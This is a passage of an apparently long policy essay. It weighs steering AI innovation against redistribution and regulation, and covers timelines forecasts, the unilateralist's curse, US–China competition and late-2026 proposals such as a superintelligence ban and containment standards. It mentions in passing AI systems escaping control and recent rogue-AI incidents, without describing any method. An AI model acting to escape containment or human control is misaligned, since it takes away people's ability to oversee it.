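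Repayment is clearly better if no money is lost along the way. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which taxing wages does not discourage anyone from working. But real taxes and benefits lose money to administration, avoidance and weaker incentives to work. In the robot example, if more than 20% is lost, the owners cannot fully repay the workers without ending up worse off. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more when safety nets work badly.

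Other results in Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) suggest that steering is harder than favouring whatever helps workers do their jobs. They show that an innovation's value to workers depends on how well it complements their labour, how poor they are and how much more customers buy when the price falls. If customers buy little more, progress can reduce the demand for workers. The model also implies that a government that wants higher wages should favour better machines if production needs both machines and people and neither easily replaces the other. Labour then becomes the scarce input, so firms pay more for it.

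### When redistribution should take over

Korinek and Stiglitz find that as AI makes labour less valuable, steering becomes more useful at first and then less useful. Suppose the government tops up every worker's income to $50,000, and waste grows with the size of the payment, so that the last dollar of a $10,000 payment wastes 10 cents and the last dollar of a $30,000 payment wastes 30 cents. If steering raises wages by 1%, the government can reduce its payments by the amount of the raise.

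| Wage | Government payment | Wages added by steering | Waste avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $400 | About $40 |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $200 | About $60 |
| $5,000 | $45,000 | $50 | About $22 |

At first, falling wages make steering more valuable because each dollar earned replaces a more wasteful dollar of benefits. With these numbers, the value peaks at a wage of $25,000. Below that, a 1% raise is too small to matter much. Steering also reduces output somewhat, so beyond a threshold the government should rely more on redistribution. Any remaining steering should increasingly aim to improve people's lives in other ways, including through the meaning and company they get from work.

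Part of the dispute is about how capable AI will become. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that AGI is distant and that AI will usually work better as a partner than as a replacement. By Korinek and Stiglitz's reasoning, someone who expects AI to do almost all paid work within a few years should care more about who owns the AI and how governments tax it.

### Can anyone predict which tools help workers?

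In Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea*, the economics blogger Noah Smith imagines an economist in 1870 who knows that electricity, cars and mass production are coming and has to decide which of them will be good for workers. Cars would obviously hurt people who looked after horses, but nobody could have known how many people would work in car factories or what they would earn. An economic model would not help, because its results would depend on numbers that nobody could estimate from older technologies.

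Experts in the technology make the same kind of mistake. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2022 radiologists were in short supply worldwide. Smith concludes that a panel deciding which AI research to encourage would reward and punish projects more or less at random.

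The problem may be deeper than poor forecasting. In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a tool's effect on workers is not a feature of the tool. Fertiliser automates nothing and makes farm workers more productive, but farms need fewer of them because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job, but they also led banks to open more branches, which helped employment. The number of tellers fell because of the iPhone, as customers with mobile banking stopped visiting branches.

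Supporters of steering also classify similar tools differently. Korinek and Stiglitz give navigation systems as an example of AI that helps workers, because they let people who do not know a city work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing apps as pro-worker, because the apps made taxi drivers' knowledge of routes unnecessary. As new drivers arrived, drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

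In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans finds a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people expertise may make it less valuable. By that standard, universal education would have mixed effects on workers, though few people would call it bad for them. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up Gans's other complaint, that advocates have not clearly identified what the market gets wrong.

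Steering could also block benefits that nobody has foreseen. In *AI*, the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, gives the example of AT&T's mechanical switches, which replaced one of the most common jobs for American women, that of telephone operator. Many operators were still out of work years later or had moved into worse-paid jobs, but the next generation of young women found other work. If the government had protected the operators' jobs, it might have delayed the digital switches behind modern telecommunications. EIG also warns that a few large AI companies, which know far more than regulators, could shape the rules to keep competitors out.

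EIG would rather help displaced workers move to new jobs, with policies that are useful whether or not AI disrupts employment. Smith proposes two measures that don't require anyone to judge a particular AI tool. The first is a stronger safety net, including nearly universal cash benefits that the government could increase quickly. The second is a tax on profits that would rise automatically if labour's share of national income fell too low.

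### Replies to the prediction problem

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that it is hard to target pro-worker AI "in the abstract". They propose concentrating on health care and education, where the government already pays most or much of the bill, and letting competing projects show what works. Such projects can help answer small questions. For example, when a delivery platform in China added a chatbot that made phone calls for drivers with hearing impairments, those drivers' customer ratings caught up with those of other drivers. But a trial like this cannot answer Smith's question of how many drivers the industry will employ ten years later.

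The tax proposal avoids the problem of officials having to classify tools, because it applies equal rates to all of them. The current tax code also influences which tools companies buy, so leaving it alone is not neutral. Tadepalli calls the proposals on taxes, competition and worker voice "quite coherent" but says they are really redistribution. That seems only half right for taxes, because equal rates would redistribute income but also change what firms buy and therefore what developers can sell.

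The example of the overpaid worker and the machine is a reasonable reply to Gans and AEI, because it describes a specific way that markets can lead to wasteful automation. It is uncertain how common this is. The example supports removing incentives for such automation more than it supports choosing particular inventions.

Redistribution also has weaknesses. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that voters would support very large payments for long, and they point out that jobs also provide identity and pride. Both sides can cite history. Smith's 1870 story ends well, although that outcome required new taxes, welfare states and labour laws as well as growth. Acemoglu instead cites the first Industrial Revolution in Britain, when workers' real incomes stagnated for most of a century.

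Studies from 2026 do not settle how much AI has harmed employment. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found weaker permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. This uncertainty favours measures that a government can expand or reverse, such as cash benefits and tax changes, over a lasting commitment to one kind of tool.

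### Lost wages and lost lives

Redistribution is the part of this dispute that applies least to catastrophic risk. Money can make up for lost wages and some of the damage from a cyberattack, but it cannot compensate people who have died. In terms of Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a deadly catastrophe is like redistribution in which every dollar is lost, which is the case where prevention is worth most. Their threshold does not apply either, because it depends on wages eventually becoming a small part of what people live on, and people's lives do not become less important as AI improves.

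Smith's fallback of letting innovation continue and fixing problems later is also much riskier for engineered pandemics than for job losses. Job losses usually build up over months or years, so a government has time to raise benefits, but an engineered pandemic could spread before anyone had a vaccine.

The demand for a clear market failure is easier to meet. Gans and AEI both accept that pollution justifies intervening, and the danger a model poses to strangers is the same kind of externality.

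The prediction problem applies only partly. Testers can check before release whether a model can explain how to make a toxin, because that depends mostly on the model, though they sometimes miss the ability. It is harder to predict whether a tool for finding software flaws will make the world safer, because that depends on who uses it and how fast hospitals install fixes, just as fertiliser's effect on farm jobs depends on how much people eat. Governments should therefore find it easier to identify some dangerous abilities than to choose the technology that will do the most good. The concern about losing unforeseen benefits still applies fully, because a restricted model might also have helped researchers develop medicines.

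Helping workers can also conflict with preventing dangerous uses of AI. An AI biology assistant that lets a technician do a specialist's work might raise the technician's pay, but it could also help a novice make a pathogen. A government that funds such tools to help workers would still need to test them for dangerous uses.

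## How the two approaches compare on speed, cooperation and error

Governments may have less time to prepare for AI that can take over AI research than they have to respond to job losses. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

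The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues projected this forward in several ways. Their model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. A simpler projection, based on how much more productive researchers say AI makes them, gives mid-2028.

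These dates are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, and have not worked out why their previous model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large. The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April 2026, one member's median date had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

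### Which measures could act in time

| Measure | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | First deadlines, December 2026 | 3 months |
| SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | In force January 2026 | 12 months |
| RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | In force January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | AI Act proposed April 2021 | Enforceable August 2026 | 64 months |
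| UK Alignment Project | Launched July 2025 | Grants announced February 2026 | 7 months |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Announced August 2023 | Final, August 2025 | 24 months |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | US call for designs, December 2016 | First standards, August 2024 | 92 months |

Neither approach is consistently faster. The figure for SB 53 leaves out the much of 2024 that its sponsor spent on the bill that the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, California took almost two years. The research projects also look faster than they are, since none of the three results is a technology in general use. After seven months the Alignment Project had only chosen whom to fund, and organisations are still replacing their old encryption.

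If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in September 2027, a government that started in January would have eight months. Most new laws and almost any new technology would take longer than that, so the government would have to use existing powers and tools. The EU's AI Office can already demand information and evaluate models, and New York's new office will be able to write detailed rules from January. Governments could also pay hospitals to install available software fixes, or give existing research teams more money. Companies could act fastest, because they can decide on their own to adopt a waiting period before using a new model for research.

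In 18 months, by mid-2028, another state could pass a law like SB 53, and LawZero, which plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, might have a monitor for sale. In three or four years, a contest like DARPA's could produce widely used tools. In *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety expects that making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably will take years. Replacing today's agents with a different kind of AI would probably take at least as long, so it depends on the slower forecasts being right or on a slowdown.

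Slow projects can still be worth starting. If a project has a 30% chance of finishing in time to prevent $1 billion of harm, it is worth spending up to $300 million on, even if it would be useless if it finished late. Many projects would still be useful then. A vaccine factory that opens in 2029 is valuable even if AI can do its own research by 2027, provided that people are still in control.

### The unilateralist's curse and its reverse

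A measure may also need many governments or companies to cooperate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one member of a group can act for everybody. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, the wealthy landowner Thomas Austin, to decide in 1859 that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

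Suppose that every member of a group wants what is best for the group, but each has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If the group has N members, then

chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each member of a group independently has a 16% chance of going ahead with a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 50% in a group of four and 75% in a group of eight. This can happen without anyone being selfish or unusually careless. AI developers also profit from going ahead, so the chance is probably higher for them.

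The same arithmetic helps when a good project needs only one supporter, a case in which Sandberg says the curse becomes a blessing. If five funders each have a 40% chance of backing a sound defensive project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. A ban needs every country to comply, so if five countries each have a 90% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵ = 59%. Each country would have to be about 98% reliable to raise that to 90%.

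Much of the gap comes from assuming that the decisions are independent, but funders often read the same research and ask the same advisers. If all five funders always made the same choice, the chance of funding would be only 40%. Five countries that always acted alike would keep the ban 90% of the time. Real cases lie between full independence and full agreement. One country's departure gives the others a reason to leave, but trade penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol can keep them all in the agreement.

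The 92% is also only the chance that the defence is funded. If the defence works only when all five countries require people to use it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance of success is 0.92 × 0.59 = 54%, slightly lower than for the ban. DNA screening is close to this case, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Air filters depend much less on cooperation, because they protect the people in a building whatever other countries do.

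The curse can affect funders too. If each of the five has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a protective one, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them pays for it. Some agreements have the reverse problem, in which any one member can block a good idea. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, and some treaties take effect only if every signatory ratifies them. An international ban could therefore fail if one country refuses to join or if one later breaks it.

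Bostrom and colleagues advise people in these situations to hold back, either by deferring to the group or by demanding more evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, members of a group of four do best if they act only when their estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that societies already suppress too many good ideas, such as Ignaz Semmelweis's plea that his fellow doctors wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, in the past, their advice might not have done more good than harm. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse does not affect every kind of decision-maker. These objections are convincing for an unpopular theory, which other people can test and reject, but much less so for releasing the files of a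 dangerous AI model, which nobody can take back.

### Competition with China

Many American politicians and companies argue that strict rules would help China overtake the United States. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and concludes that it does not achieve its own goal of national security.

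A game with invented numbers can illustrate the dispute. A country that drops its safety rules gains an advantage worth 4, and its rival loses 4. Dropping the rules also leads to accidents and criminal use, which reduce each country's total by 3. The table shows one country's total.

| | Rival keeps its rules | Rival drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules | 0 | −7 |
| Drop the rules | +1 | −6 |

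Each country does better by 1 if it drops the rules, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop them and end up at −6, when they could have had 0. On these numbers, only an enforceable agreement would help.

Abiri's argument implies that the advantage is worth less than this, because AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. If the advantage were worth 2, a country that dropped its rules alone would end up at −1. If its rival had dropped its rules, the country would get −5 by keeping its own and −6 by dropping them. With these payoffs, a country should keep its rules even without an agreement. The choice depends on whether a country gains more from a temporary lead than it loses through its own carelessness.

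Abiri's main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures date from 2025, and companies' unreleased models may be further ahead than their public ones. Supporters of racing could also reply that a lead of a few months would be worth far more once AI could improve itself, because the leader might then pull away. Lifland and colleagues expect that kind of acceleration, but they think China could probably steal the method for training such a model, and perhaps the model itself, which would keep the lead short.

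Fast diffusion also weakens the case for restraint by one country. If rivals are only months behind, a ban in the United States alone delays a dangerous capability by months. Abiri also claims that well-designed rules often help innovation, but this relies heavily on research about environmental regulation. The claim is more plausible for testing and reporting than for a long pause, so Abiri's argument supports laws like SB 53 better than it supports a national ban.

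Money for defences raises fewer of these difficulties, because a country can fund better vaccines or software repairs without giving up its lead. It can also pay for technology that makes agreements easier to enforce. Davenport's *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down* describes start-ups, including Lucid Computing and Amodo Design, whose software would check whether AI developers were obeying limits agreed by the American and Chinese governments. Most of those limits do not exist yet. The paper cites a Council on Foreign Relations survey in which 80% of AI experts expected regulation to remain fragmented, and 70% thought a major accident was the most likely cause of change. If they are right, having the checking tools ready before an accident would be useful, because governments might suddenly be willing to agree after it.

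### Mistaken rules and mistaken bets

Governments will make mistakes with both approaches, partly because even inventors misjudge their own technology. Sandberg recalls that when someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. Soviet officials made a different mistake when they let Ufimtsev publish his radar research because they saw no military use for it.

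A wish to protect people can also lead someone to act on a mistaken judgment of a threat. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. After the war began, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this disclosure with setting off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but he could no longer undo the effects of his disclosure.

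| Mistake | How people notice it | How they can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is too weak | Through tests or an accident | By amending the rule, though the harm remains |
| The rule is too strict | With difficulty, because nobody sees the missing products | By repealing it, often against firms that benefit |
| The technology fails | Through missed targets or few users | By ending the funding |
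| The technology is dangerous | Through misuse or an accident | Often they cannot, once the knowledge has spread |

Funding a technology that fails is usually the least expensive of these mistakes. ARIA cancelled its £18 million award before spending the money, and a funder with ten projects can afford for most of them to fail. A rule normally covers a whole industry, so a mistake in it affects every company at once.

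Rules that are too strict can last a long time. Canada prohibited margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. Repealing a rule may not undo all the harm it caused. The US government can order inventors to keep a patent secret if publishing it would harm national security, and Sandberg cites research suggesting that these orders reduced later inventions even after the government lifted them. Legislators can limit such harm by giving a restriction an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make their case again.

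Some early bans carry little risk of this kind. In October 1995 the United Nations issued a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, and it came into force in July 1998, before any army had used such weapons in battle. Interest in them was low, so the ban would have done little harm even if the fear had been exaggerated. A mistaken ban on frontier AI, by contrast, could prevent many useful things, including medicines. But a rule that wrongly allowed a catastrophe would be worse, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

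Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when it spreads slowly or unevenly, because people can observe its effects and develop protection, as they did with cars. AI models spread quickly, and developers can use them internally before anyone outside has seen them. Early evidence from testing is therefore more valuable under either approach, because it may be the only warning.

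### Industry influence

Companies can push both approaches towards mistakes that benefit them. Under incremental regulation, they may want more rules or fewer. Abiri thinks AI companies mostly want freedom from oversight and use the fear of China to get it. But established industries have often asked governments to restrict their competitors, as Canada's dairy farmers did. The American music and film industries supported bills to outlaw gramophones and video recorders. Those bills failed or ended in a tax on blank recording media that paid the same industries.

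A strict rule can also protect large companies from smaller competitors without banning anything. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but half for one with $10 million. SB 53 mostly avoids this by applying its main duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Influence over grants is harder to see. Sandberg observes that academic research follows funding "perhaps too readily", so a company that helps pay for a programme might draw researchers towards problems it wants solved anyway and away from investigating the company's own accidents. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money for the UK's Alignment Project. That is a good reason to publish how projects were chosen and to keep donors out of the decision, though it does not show that OpenAI influenced the choice.

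Outsiders can read successive drafts of a bill, which is how they know that late changes weakened SB 53, but they rarely see the research proposals that a funder rejected. A poor grant programme can also be nearly as hard to end as a poor rule because, according to Sandberg, researchers greet new funding with excitement and strongly resist cuts.

### The main proposals of late 2026

The strictest proposal in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial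 superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

The bill combines an ex ante rule for advanced AI with a ban meant to change what companies build. Unlike most proposals for redirected development, it offers no alternative. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, lists export controls and international agreements but no money for research on safer systems.

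The bill's definition of superintelligence is also very broad, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the banned traits, by the sponsors' own account. This is a serious flaw, since a model could match people at many tasks without being close to escaping their control. The second half of the definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the danger but much harder to test for.

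On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually make it public. The scientists want such models isolated from outside networks and under independent oversight until developers have shown that the models are safe to connect. According to Riehl's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), they also ask for more safety research and better containment technology, so their plan relies on both approaches. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a similar "technology stability board".

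Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the researchers' call and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. His explanation is a reason to doubt predictions of extinction, but it hardly counts against containment standards, which exist to prevent engineering failures.

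| Proposal | Rules for existing kinds of AI | Changes to what people build |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and audits | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Federal approval for advanced systems | Ban on superintelligence |
| Scientists' letter | Containment standards and an incident registry | More safety research and containment technology |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Ways for governments to slow development | Technical tools for doing so |
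| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty | Continued access to current, safe uses | Halt to dangerous advances |

In their summer letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies wrote that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to slow AI development across the whole frontier (quoted in Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data*). Building those tools requires research as well as rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the treaty in the last row in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to halt dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk.

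These proposals need very different amounts of cooperation. A treaty that halts development could fail if one capable country stayed out. An incident registry would be useful even if only half the developers took part, because the other half could learn from the failures it recorded. Countries can also start testing together before they agree on a regulator. In October the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.
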